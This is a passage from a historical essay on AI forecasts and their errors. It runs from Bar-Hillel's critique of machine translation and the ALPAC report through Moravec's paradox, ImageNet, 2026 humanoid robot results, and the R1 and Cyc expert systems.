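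Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that a machine could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader. His example was a short story containing the sentence "The box was in the pen." The story doesn't mention size, but readers understand "pen" correctly because they already know that a toy box fits in a playpen and not in a writing pen. A computer could read the whole book without learning this.

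His colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine this knowledge. He called the idea "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people know more facts than anyone could write down. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them. A translating machine would have to do the same, and nobody had a serious proposal for how.

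Bar-Hillel admitted that he didn't know how common such sentences were, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he thought that as long as they occurred sometimes, a person would still have to check everything the machine produced.

Some colleagues disputed this. Masterman (1959) set a lower standard and argued that a machine could produce "reasonably idiomatic" translations without help. Ellis (1959), in *Human Translateability Test*, read the sentence about the box and a similar one about an inkstand to eight people without the surrounding story. The listeners were baffled too, and one asked whether "pen" was short for penitentiary. The test showed that people need context, but Bar-Hillel had never denied that.

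His argument has two weaker points. He had shown that the machine needs knowledge, but only assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down. He also set the standard at the work of an average qualified translator, who makes mistakes, so a machine could fail on a few sentences about pens and still do as well overall.

In 1960 Bar-Hillel wrote that only machines able to learn could ever translate consistently well. Two years later he rejected that possibility too, telling an audience of specialists that translation by fixed rules was dead and that translation by learning machines was "still-born" (Bar-Hillel, 1962). A child masters grammar after hearing a few hundred thousand sentences, he said, but only because evolution has prepared the child's brain for language. He thought researchers should forget about teaching computers to construct grammars until someone could build a computer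 that started out like a newborn baby, and he called "induction" from large collections of text just "a magic word". The same year, in *The Future of Machine Translation*, he told general readers that the hopes "many of us had a decade ago" had proved largely unrealizable (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

### The fallacy of the first step

Bar-Hillel's criticism of his colleagues' reasoning has lasted better than his conclusion. He criticized them for treating a small success as the start of a continuous path to the goal, a mistake now known as the fallacy of the first step. Dreyfus illustrated the same mistake with a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon.

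Bar-Hillel gave a numerical example. Suppose a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program settles the meaning of sixteen words and leaves three options for each of the other four, so about eighty renderings remain (3⁴ = 81). The program seems to have removed more than 99% of the problem, but the sixteen words it settled were the easy ones, and the last four may take many times the effort of all the others. He called this the "80% fallacy", a name he borrowed from earlier writers.

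He also explained why success in one task may reveal little about another. By 1962 a computer had learned to improve at checkers, and some people expected that a computer could learn to translate in the same way. However, the programmer had given the checkers machine all the rules of the game and a good set of strategies, and training only changed how it ranked those strategies. A translation program would have to discover the rules itself. In the Georgetown demonstration, people had worked out nearly all the rules for the machine.

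Grammar also turned out harder than he had expected. Dostert's hundred rules were far too few, and each improvement in a grammar of the usual type required a huge number of extra rules. One of the best programs of 1962 took twelve minutes to analyse a 35-word sentence, cost about $100 to do so, and produced several analyses without choosing between them. A later version took about a minute.

### The ALPAC report

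By 1963 the American government had funded machine translation research for about a decade. The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation wanted advice on what to do next, so in 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had asked in 1961 whether the optimists would be proved right in his lifetime. Two of the members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it.

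ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) first considered whether machine translation was needed, and reported no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee also thought that scientists who often needed Russian papers could learn to read them in 200 hours or less.

They then looked at quality, partly through a 1965 study of people reading English translations of Russian scientific documents. The table compares the readers' results with those for ordinary human translations.

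| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, machine output edited by a person | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, machine output edited by a person | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Raw output was usable but tiring to read, and editing it didn't save money. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown group tried to produce useful translations, but people had to correct them, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than translating by hand. ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help, "and none is in immediate prospect". It also printed some of the 1954 translations beside recent output. The 1954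 translations read better because that program only had to translate sentences chosen for it.

The committee recommended spending on better ways to measure translation quality, faster human translation, and aids such as specialized glossaries. Pierce separately asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computer research on language as a science. Hutchins (1996) wrote in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years and left the public believing that the idea was hopeless. Nelson (1967) counted only a small number of American institutions still working on it. The committee was not solely responsible, however, because the projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had stopped before the report came out, and the Georgetown project had received no money after 1963. A group at the University of Texas continued until 1975.

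Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical, but he objects to its method. The members considered only the American government's need for Russian documents and ignored business and every other language. They compared a demonstration built around chosen sentences with general systems working on unseen text, and two of the four systems were still prototypes. Of 22 translators who tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight easier and six no different, yet the main report quoted at length from one who disliked it. The committee's often repeated figure of $20 million for the research also included other work, and Hutchins puts the real cost nearer $12 or $13 million.

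ALPAC's conclusion was a good forecast, though. It concerned the immediate future and stayed true for decades. Readers who took "not soon" to mean "never" overcorrected.

### Translation learned from text

Machine translation recovered when researchers stopped trying to write down the rules. In the late 1980s a group at IBM began to use the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. Their program, which was given no grammar, estimated from more than a million pairs of sentences how likely each English word was to correspond to each French one. To translate a French sentence *f*, it looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). The first factor is the probability that someone would write *e*, which the program estimated from how often short sequences of English words occur. The second is the probability that *f* would be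 the French translation of *e*.

Google opened a free statistical translation service in 2006. Such systems often produced clumsy sentences and handled words poorly when the clue to their meaning was more than a few words away. In 2016 Google began to replace its system with a neural network that processed whole sentences. The transformer, a network design from 2017, calculates how much each word in a passage should affect the interpretation of every other word, so "toy box" can change how the network represents "pen". Language models use the same design. They learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, most of which isn't translations, and can then perform many tasks, including translation.

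Researchers made their tests harder as measured quality rose quickly. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that their system matched professional translators on Chinese news when judges scored single sentences. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk soon showed that judges preferred the human versions more strongly when they saw whole documents, where a translator has to keep names and references consistent. By 2024 general language models were among the best systems at the Conference on Machine Translation, the field's annual competition. Its organizers subtitled their 2025 report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets" and chose harder texts because ordinary ones no longer distinguished well between the best systems.

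Translation remains much worse for languages with little written text to learn from, such as Maasai. Neural systems also produce smooth sentences even when the translation is wrong, so a hospital or a court still needs someone to check the result. In 1960, Bar-Hillel warned against systems that always produce smooth sentences, because a reader has no way to notice the wrong ones. He thought it safer for a machine to indicate which translations were uncertain.

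### Scoring the two forecasts

The ratio of actual to predicted time for Dostert's forecast depends on what he meant by translation "in important functional areas of several languages".

| What counts as success | Year | Ratio, if he predicted five years | Ratio, if he predicted three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-English systems in regular use at two laboratories, with rough output | 1963 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
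| Canadian weather forecasts, with little editing | 1977 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Neural translation of general text in several languages | 2016 | 12.4 | 20.7 |

The last row fits his words best, because he promised several languages and believed the experiment had shown that nobody would need to edit the output. He underestimated the difficulty by a factor of about twelve, even if we use his more cautious date.

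Bar-Hillel's claim has no such ratio, because he predicted that the task would take forever. It is the clearest early overcorrection in AI. He was right that the methods of 1960 would fail and that translation requires knowledge of the world. Macklovitch (1995) adds that the pen sentence also requires reasoning about that knowledge. But Bar-Hillel was wrong to think that machines couldn't acquire the knowledge or the ability to reason about it. Language models now resolve the pen sentence, but it is so famous that the answer may have been in their training data. Winograd schemas are a better test. In these sentences, only knowledge of the world reveals what a word such as "they" refers to. A translator into French often has to know this, because French has two words for "they". In 2019 a language model scored over 90% on a standard set of 273 schemas, though some may have been easier than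 they looked, since a model can sometimes guess the answer from which words usually go together.

Bar-Hillel had warned against extrapolating from early successes, but he made the same mistake with early failures. He concluded that no method would learn language from text because the methods he had seen could not, and neural networks later proved him wrong. His first estimates were much better. In 1951 he had asked for the frequencies of word sequences, which the IBM group later used. In 1953 he guessed that machine translation might need trillions of bits of storage, and in 2007 researchers at Google described a translation system that used a record of word sequences from up to two trillion words of text.

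## Vision and robots: why easy human tasks proved hard

Bar-Hillel had concluded that translation needs knowledge of the world. Computer vision researchers, who try to make machines identify what is in front of a camera, reached the same conclusion about a task that had looked much easier. In *The Summer Vision Project* (1966), Papert set out how MIT's summer workers would build "a significant part of a visual system". Their programs would divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the shape and surface of each region, and then name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones.

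Papert dated the memo 7 July. By the end of the month, the programs were supposed to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that had a single colour or texture on each face and didn't overlap, against a plain background. In August the group would move on to objects with busier surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

Papert divided the work among eleven people, and he chose the task partly because they could work on parts of it independently. He promised less than people often claim when they retell this as a plan to solve vision in one summer, sometimes with a single undergraduate doing all the work.

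Three years later the laboratory was still struggling with the July objects. Minsky and Papert (1969) wrote in their *1968–1969 Progress Report* that, with very few exceptions, past attempts to analyse scenes by computer had been "rather fruitless". One of their test scenes was three white cubes on a dark background, lit by one lamp. A person looking at the scene sees three cubes, but the brightness changed not only at the cubes' edges, as they expected, but also at shadows, a crack between two cubes, the reflection of one cube in another and a spot of dirt. The group had a chain of programs that could recognize blocks, wedges and pyramids, but finding the edges was "still a problem".

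Minsky and Papert blamed the usual design, in which a program removed noise from the picture, sharpened it, found edges, grouped them into objects and then identified the objects. Each stage passed its mistakes on to the next. If each of the five stages were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, the whole program would be right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Improving the stages would not have solved the problem, because a program often needs to know what an object is to tell whether a faint line is an edge, but it needs the edges to identify the object.

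Researchers proposed letting the later stages of a vision program correct the earlier ones. A program supplied with information about blocks can use it to predict where a missing edge should be and check only that place, which takes much less computation than searching the whole picture. But someone has to supply that information, and a program for kitchens would need a different set.

The 1966 plan presented vision as a collection of small jobs. Papert had noticed that finding objects and describing them were "inseparable in practice", but he still expected quick progress. If he wanted the programs to name tools and cups by the end of August, he was allowing about eight weeks. Programs first became good at naming everyday objects in ordinary photographs in about 2012, roughly 300 times as long after the plan as he had predicted. That ratio overstates his error, because a few cups on a plain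 table are much easier to name than objects in ordinary photographs, and because dividing any long delay by eight weeks gives a large number.

### Why seeing looked easy

People can list the steps of long division, so a programmer can count them and guess how long the program will take to write. Recognizing a cup feels like a single step because nobody can list the steps involved.

Minsky, Papert and their students found that stacking children's blocks, which is easy for people, was hard to program a robot to do. According to *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, their robot had a mechanical hand and a television camera, and making it work took several years and hundreds of small programs. Some programs used touch to check that a block was where the camera showed it, and others checked that the robot had carried out each planned step. The programmers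 also had to keep it from taking blocks from the tower it was building. Minsky concluded that many everyday problems are more complicated than the puzzles adults consider hard, and that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known statement of this idea in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox.

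Moravec used evolution to explain why easy human tasks proved hard for machines. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those whose senses failed them tended to die before they could breed. Natural selection has therefore made these skills extremely efficient, and people use them without knowing how they work. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and argued that it only seems difficult because people aren't yet good at it.

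*The Universal Robot*, a later essay by Moravec, quantifies the gap. William Shanks spent several years in the nineteenth century calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that average computers were by then a million times better than people at arithmetic. For the efficient parts of the nervous system, he took the computing needed to match the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain. This gave ten trillion operations per second, the combined speed of about ten thousand of the Cray supercomputers of the day.

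Moravec's paradox is the field's most explicit general rule for estimating difficulty. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that whatever people find hard is hard for machines too, an assumption that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later listed among the recurring fallacies of AI. Moravec proposed instead that the longer our ancestors have had a skill, the longer a machine should take to acquire it. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker used this idea to forecast that machines would threaten stock analysts and petrochemical engineers, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades.

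The rule ranks tasks by difficulty but doesn't show when machines will be able to do them. Moravec based his dates on computer power, and he expected machines to equal people within forty years, by 2028.

### Image recognition after 2012

Image recognition is a good test of the rule, because sight is an ancient skill and researchers measured progress in nearly the same way every year. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed to write programs that named the main object in each photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories that included more than 100 breeds of dog. The organizers counted an error only if all five of a program's guesses for a photograph were wrong.

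| Year | Error rate of the winning program |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |
| 2017 | 2.3% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a neural network. The runner-up, which used hand-designed visual features, had an error rate of 26.2%, about the same as the previous year's winner. After practising on the categories, the researcher Andrej Karpathy made errors on 5.1% of a sample. A second person with less practice made errors on 12%, so "human level" on this test depends heavily on the person tested.

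The winning network learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, and its first layer came to detect edges although nobody had given it rules for finding them. Minsky and Papert really had been stopped by missing knowledge, but they were wrong to assume that people would have to write it down. Bar-Hillel had made the same mistake about translation.

Researchers had worked out most of the science behind these networks before Moravec published his book, as Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. They then had to wait for graphics processors, chips designed for video games that also train neural networks quickly, and for millions of labelled photographs, which hardly existed before the internet. Almost nobody knew in 1988 that much of the remaining work was what Armstrong and Sotala call grind.

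This outcome counts against the rule, which gave no reason in 2011 to expect the error rate to fall by more than four fifths in the next four years. But it partly supports Moravec's explanation. He had said that perception was hard because it takes an enormous amount of computation, and machine perception improved once computation became cheap. He was also right in 1988 that vision would stay hard for a long time.

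Some people still overestimated the difficulty after it had fallen. In September 2014 Randall Munroe's web comic *xkcd* showed a programmer asking for a research team and five years to write a program that could tell whether a photograph contained a bird. Munroe added a note saying that people were still working on the problem half a century after the MIT summer project. The photo-sharing site Flickr put a working bird detector online the next month. The joke depended on a belief about difficulty that was two years out of date, although a comic isn't a forecast and Flickr's engineers had already been working on image recognition.

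The rule also gets the order of some tasks wrong. Good neural translation of general text came in 2016, after the big improvements in image recognition, although the rule predicts the opposite order because language is much younger than sight. Moravec's paradox has lasted much longer than most corrections in AI, and it was a useful reply to the optimism of 1966. It was less useful as a lasting lesson because it gave researchers no way to tell when a hard task was about to become easy.

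ImageNet measured only one part of seeing. In 2019 a group led by researchers at MIT published ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects lying at odd angles or in unexpected places, such as a hammer on a bed. Leading programs were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. Later models trained on far more pictures recovered much of the loss. But a robot picking up the hammer also needs estimates of how far away it is, which end to hold and how heavy it will be, and a program can name every object in a photograph without providing any of these.

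### The tasks that nobody mentions

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan makes the more basic objection that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox, and that it seems true only because of the tasks people choose to discuss. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. AI researchers talk mostly about tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, or the reverse, such as searching the web.

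AI researchers rarely mention tasks that are easy for both humans and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is, because there is nothing left to study. They also neglect tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, because nobody is making progress.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each of four groups: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. Knowing that a task is hard for people then doesn't help predict whether it is hard for machines. But if everyone ignores the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, all of the remaining 50 fit Moravec's paradox.

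The objection predates Narayanan's January 2026 essay. The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* lists single-digit arithmetic as easy for both people and computers, and protein folding and geopolitical forecasting as hard for both. The post still describes the paradox as a useful observation that needs rewording.

The objection seems fair, and it defeats the popular version of the rule, that anything hard for people must be easy for machines. It doesn't defeat the more modest claim that human effort is a poor guide to machine difficulty, because a few clear exceptions are enough to establish that. The forum post's list also weakens the objection. Programs became very good at predicting the shapes of folded proteins in 2020, so "hard for both" may only mean that no machine can do the task yet.

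Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Moravec's evidence that reasoning is easy came from programs such as STRIPS, a planner from around 1970 that worked out how to rearrange blocks or move a robot between rooms. Such programs work when someone has specified all the rules, as in chess, but fail in ordinary situations that require common sense. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning can't be separated from the older abilities it is built on. He thinks machines improve quickly where they can check their own answers, which they can do in chess but not in law. AI's progress in mathematics during 2026 fits this explanation, since a computer can check a proof, but it counts against his suggestion that superhuman reasoning may be a myth.

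In his view, the rule has encouraged both alarmism about superintelligent reasoning and false comfort about robotics. If everyone believes robotics is hard because the skills it requires took so long to evolve, they won't prepare for a breakthrough like the one in vision. He advises against trying to predict breakthroughs and recommends preparing for technologies that already work, such as driverless cars, because businesses take many years to adopt them. This may be good advice for governments, but it doesn't help anyone estimate when a robot will be able to wash dishes.

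### Robots in 2026

Robots improved quickly in 2026. In July, Google DeepMind released a model that could control a humanoid robot's whole body. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes asking the robot, Apollo 2, to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. It walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin. She acknowledges that the robots need to move faster and that their hands are not yet as capable as human hands.

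Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects the company's success rates. These are some of the results for Apollo, which used one type of hand for picking things up and a more dexterous type for the other tasks:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking objects up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking objects up from a table | 68.4% |
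| Picking objects up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The robot has to line up the thread to screw in a bulb, and it succeeded at this less than half as often as at unscrewing one. Most people would guess that the two tasks are about equally hard. Small differences like lining up a thread don't show up in a list of chores, which makes it hard to estimate how difficult household work will be.

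In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next model. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and serving food with tongs, and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the type of task. At the top of that range, the robot would succeed at using a dustpan 64% of the time.

The most impressive result came from working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2 picked metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order they were needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. This shows that a humanoid robot can do a useful job outside a laboratory, at least in a trial. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind hasn't disclosed the number of attempts, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving. The number of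 attempts matters because a robot that succeeded in 24 out of 25 would also score 96%, but its true success rate could easily be as low as 80%.

The factory result is also weak evidence of how the robot would perform in homes. Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that performance rose markedly after a few weeks of extra training and dropped only slightly on the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). A few weeks of training for one job is worthwhile in a factory, because the robot will then handle the same brackets thousands of times. A household has hundreds of different objects, some of them soft, wet or fragile, and the people who live there keep moving them. Even with a 96% success rate, a robot putting away fifty dishes would fail with about two of them.

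General-purpose language models can now operate some robots too, but how well they do depends on what they control. The AI company Anthropic found in its own experiments that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly. They do much better when they instruct a separate controller that has already learned how to move. This division between general reasoning and specially trained movement is close to what Moravec would have expected.

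Unlike Papert, some roboticists have recently overestimated how hard tasks would be. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for humanoid robots, which he demonstrated himself. They ranged from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a man's shirt. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots beat the test within months. Holson had overestimated how hard the tasks were to demonstrate. He also thought home robots were fifteen years away, which would mean about 2040. That estimate depends on whether a robot can do such tasks every day in a stranger's house, and no result from 2026 settles that.

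## Expert systems and the warnings of 1984

By the mid-1970s, most AI researchers had learned from failed forecasts not to announce dates for human-level machines. Expert systems were the first test of whether they would stay cautious when they had a new kind of task and funding returned. An expert system is a program that gives advice on one narrow subject, such as infections or computer parts, by applying rules that programmers have collected from specialists. It only has to reason like a trained adult, which Moravec thought was fairly easy for machines, and doesn't have to see or move.

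### How an expert system works

The builder of an expert system watches a specialist work through real cases, asks for the reason behind each decision and writes the answers down as if-then rules. A garage might use these three:

1. If the engine won't turn over and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and more than five years old, then it needs replacing.
3. If the battery needs replacing and the car has automatic stop-start, then fit a heavy-duty battery.

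Suppose a driver types in that the engine won't turn over, the headlights are dim, the battery is seven years old and the car has stop-start. In forward chaining, the program looks for a rule whose conditions are all on this list. Rule 1 fits, so the program adds "the battery is flat" to the list. Rule 2 then fits, and its conclusion makes rule 3 fit too. In backward chaining, the program starts from a possible conclusion, finds a rule that leads to it and prompts the driver only for the facts that the rule needs.

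Builders kept the rules separate from the program that chained them. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) describes this separation as a key feature of the method. In principle, the garage could add a fourth rule without changing the others, and a hospital could use the same program with medical rules. MYCIN, a well-known medical system, used rules to link symptoms to diseases. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) points out that MYCIN had no model of how the body works or how a disease causes its symptoms.

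### R1 and the boom

The best evidence for the method was R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose the parts of their VAX computers, so most orders were unique. Someone had to check that the 90 or so components would work together and plan how to assemble them. DEC had failed three times to write an ordinary program for this job. R1 read an order, added any missing parts and drew diagrams showing how to assemble the computer.

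In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott also gave a frank account of his own estimates. The first version of R1 took three person-months and had about 250 rules. It could handle simple orders, and its mistakes on harder ones led him to guess that it contained half the knowledge it needed. He suggested that four or five more months would be enough, and this became a promise that R1 would configure at least 75% of orders correctly by the end of September 1979. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare, but the number of rules had tripled instead of doubling because special cases had needed twice as many rules as the basic job.

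In a test on 50 orders that autumn, R1 made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and people at DEC expected that it would soon get at least 90% of orders right. But from May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Some reports came from typing errors or from staff who had misunderstood the output. Faults in R1's rules or its parts list caused about three fifths of the reports, affecting roughly a quarter of all orders. The 50 test orders had been too small a sample of what customers might want.

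R1 still became very useful. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The textbook Muehlhauser quotes estimates that it was saving DEC $40 million a year by then, while Middlesex University gives $25 million.

Other companies followed. By 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development. DuPont's systems together saved it about $10 million a year, so by the higher estimate R1 alone saved four times as much. Companies that judged the method by R1 were judging it by its greatest success. At a conference in 1984, an audience member asked for successful expert systems other than R1 and added, "I don't see any." John McDermott named several, but didn't know how much their owners used them.

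Governments were also confident. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers based on logic. Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer* gives the schedule as three years for early research, four for building subsystems and three for completing a prototype. Workstations of the time could make about 100,000 logical inferences a second, and the prototype was supposed to make between 100 million and a billion. The planners also described machines that would converse in ordinary language and translate documents. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the AI funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

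### Researchers who urged caution

Drew McDermott of Yale, who did not build R1, had already criticized "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). These are names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. If a researcher calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND", people may believe that the program understands, and the researcher is the most likely to believe it. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott proposed calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced.

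The garage's first rule would then read "if G1 and G2, then G3". The program would reach the same conclusions, but nobody would suppose that it knew what a battery was. The exercise matters for forecasting because people who believe a program already understands a little will expect to finish the job by improving it. Names like G0034 remove that impression, so readers have to ask whether work on the hard part has begun.

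Senior researchers gave more warnings as the boom grew. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* that researchers had exaggerated more and more when money was scarce, and that he feared a fad would end in great disappointment, "as happened before". Two years later, Minsky and Roger Schank of Yale argued in the same magazine that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical. They thought significant advances in machine intelligence would need new ideas in programming.

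The best-known warning came at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where Drew McDermott opened a panel by describing a worst case for the next five years. The American military's Strategic Computing Initiative, which included self-driving vehicles, would collapse. Japan's project would go nowhere, every start-up company would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), shows that he didn't think this outcome, or even a milder version, was very likely, which many retellings omit. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* lists Minsky among those who gave warnings at the meeting, but he wasn't on the panel.

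Schank, who worked on programs that understand stories, used part of his time to admit that one of his own estimates had failed. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, and he now thought that he might not manage it in fifty. If answering questions about an unfamiliar story counts as understanding it, language models could do this well by about 2022. By that standard, the task took 4.8 times as long as he first predicted and at most about 0.8 times as long as his revised estimate. The revision was slightly too pessimistic, though he would probably have wanted a machine that understood stories the way people do.

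He also said that large companies were staffing new AI groups with people who had little training in the subject. When those groups failed to meet their employers' expectations, he predicted, company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Department of Defense, who controlled much of the research money. He advised researchers to ask any company starting an AI project, "When do you expect what?"

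B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University pointed out the technical mistake people made when they saw a few working systems and assumed that "all it takes is more of the same", such as 30,000 rules or faster computers. But he rejected a comparison with the failure of machine translation, because he thought translation research had rested on too few ideas and AI was now more solid.

John McDermott disagreed that disappointed customers would abandon the field. In his experience, customers expected less of a program than he did, and he thought those with mistaken expectations would simply become better informed. His view is explained by his time at DEC, where he met so much caution that he was surprised R1 survived. But R1 is also evidence against him, because according to Bobrow and colleagues, DEC almost cancelled it three times. The name "expert system" had led people to expect an instant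 expert, and the prototype kept making mistakes.

Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the American defence research agency, made the most confident prediction. Someone in the audience reminded him that the agency had funded speech recognition research in the early 1970s, then cut it sharply when it was judged a failure. Ohlander replied that the chances of the same thing happening again were "nil".

### What the boom was about

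Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about profitable, narrow programs rather than HLMI, but admits that the evidence is mixed. The 1982 *Fortune* article opened by comparing intelligent computers to the Industrial Revolution, but most of it described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. It also warned about the fallacy of the first step, which Bar-Hillel had attacked twenty years earlier. The AI historian Daniel Crevier recalled thinking at the time that general AI might be many years away but that expert systems were "just over" the horizon.

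His reading seems right about companies, though the Fifth Generation's planners had wider ambitions. It also means that people still remembered the lesson of the founders' failures, that general intelligence was far off, after funding returned. But they underestimated how hard it would be to put one specialist's knowledge into a program and maintain it.

### Rules that never stopped changing

They had missed how much work an expert system needs after its first usable version. The first version of R1 fit for regular use took less than one person-year, but by 1986 DEC had put more than 50 person-years into the system.

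| Date | Rules in R1 |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after a complete rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1986 | about 3,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

About half of the rules that DEC had added by 1986 covered new types of computer or new duties, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in a room. The rest refined how the program did its original job. In 1987, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or about twelve every working day. DEC was developing a new programming language to make the changes manageable.

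Specialists couldn't simply list what they knew. They supplied most of their knowledge by explaining what was wrong when R1 made a mistake. For two parts of the job, DEC's experts mistakenly insisted that they had told John McDermott everything relevant. Minsky had found that people are least aware of what their minds do best, and this was partly true of specialist work too.

Writing the rules was also a smaller share of the work than it appeared. The Dipmeter Advisor, which helped the oil services company Schlumberger interpret measurements from wells, used about 30% of its memory for rules and the program that applied them, and 42% for displays and controls. Its builders learned late in the project that the expert they had copied worked very differently from many of his colleagues. A team at Xerox spent three months on a system for diagnosing faulty disk drives, and then the company replaced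 the drives with a simpler model that technicians could repair by swapping one circuit board.

### Just outside the rules

Expert systems also failed abruptly when a case fell slightly outside their rules. Suppose the car's starter motor is broken and mud on the headlights makes them look dim. The three-rule program will recommend a new battery. A mechanic would wipe the lights. The garage could add a rule about mud, but then it would need others for snow, tape and a driver wearing sunglasses. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who made this problem his life's work, liked to describe a skin-disease program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles.

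Bar-Hillel had made nearly the same objection to machine translation in 1960, when he argued that nobody could write down everything a translator knows. Bobrow and colleagues called common sense a "tar pit" and advised builders to avoid any task that depended on it. They recommended tasks that take an expert an hour or two, because ordinary software could probably handle shorter ones and longer ones usually needed too much knowledge. This revision was more useful than a general warning about hype, because a manager could apply it to the next project. But the advice was about rule-based programs, and they didn't estimate when machines would have common sense.

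In 1984 Lenat started the Cyc project at a consortium that American companies had formed to compete with Japan. His staff would write down the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked, such as the fact that people who die stay dead, until the program had enough of it to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that the work would take 350 person-years and 250,000 rules.

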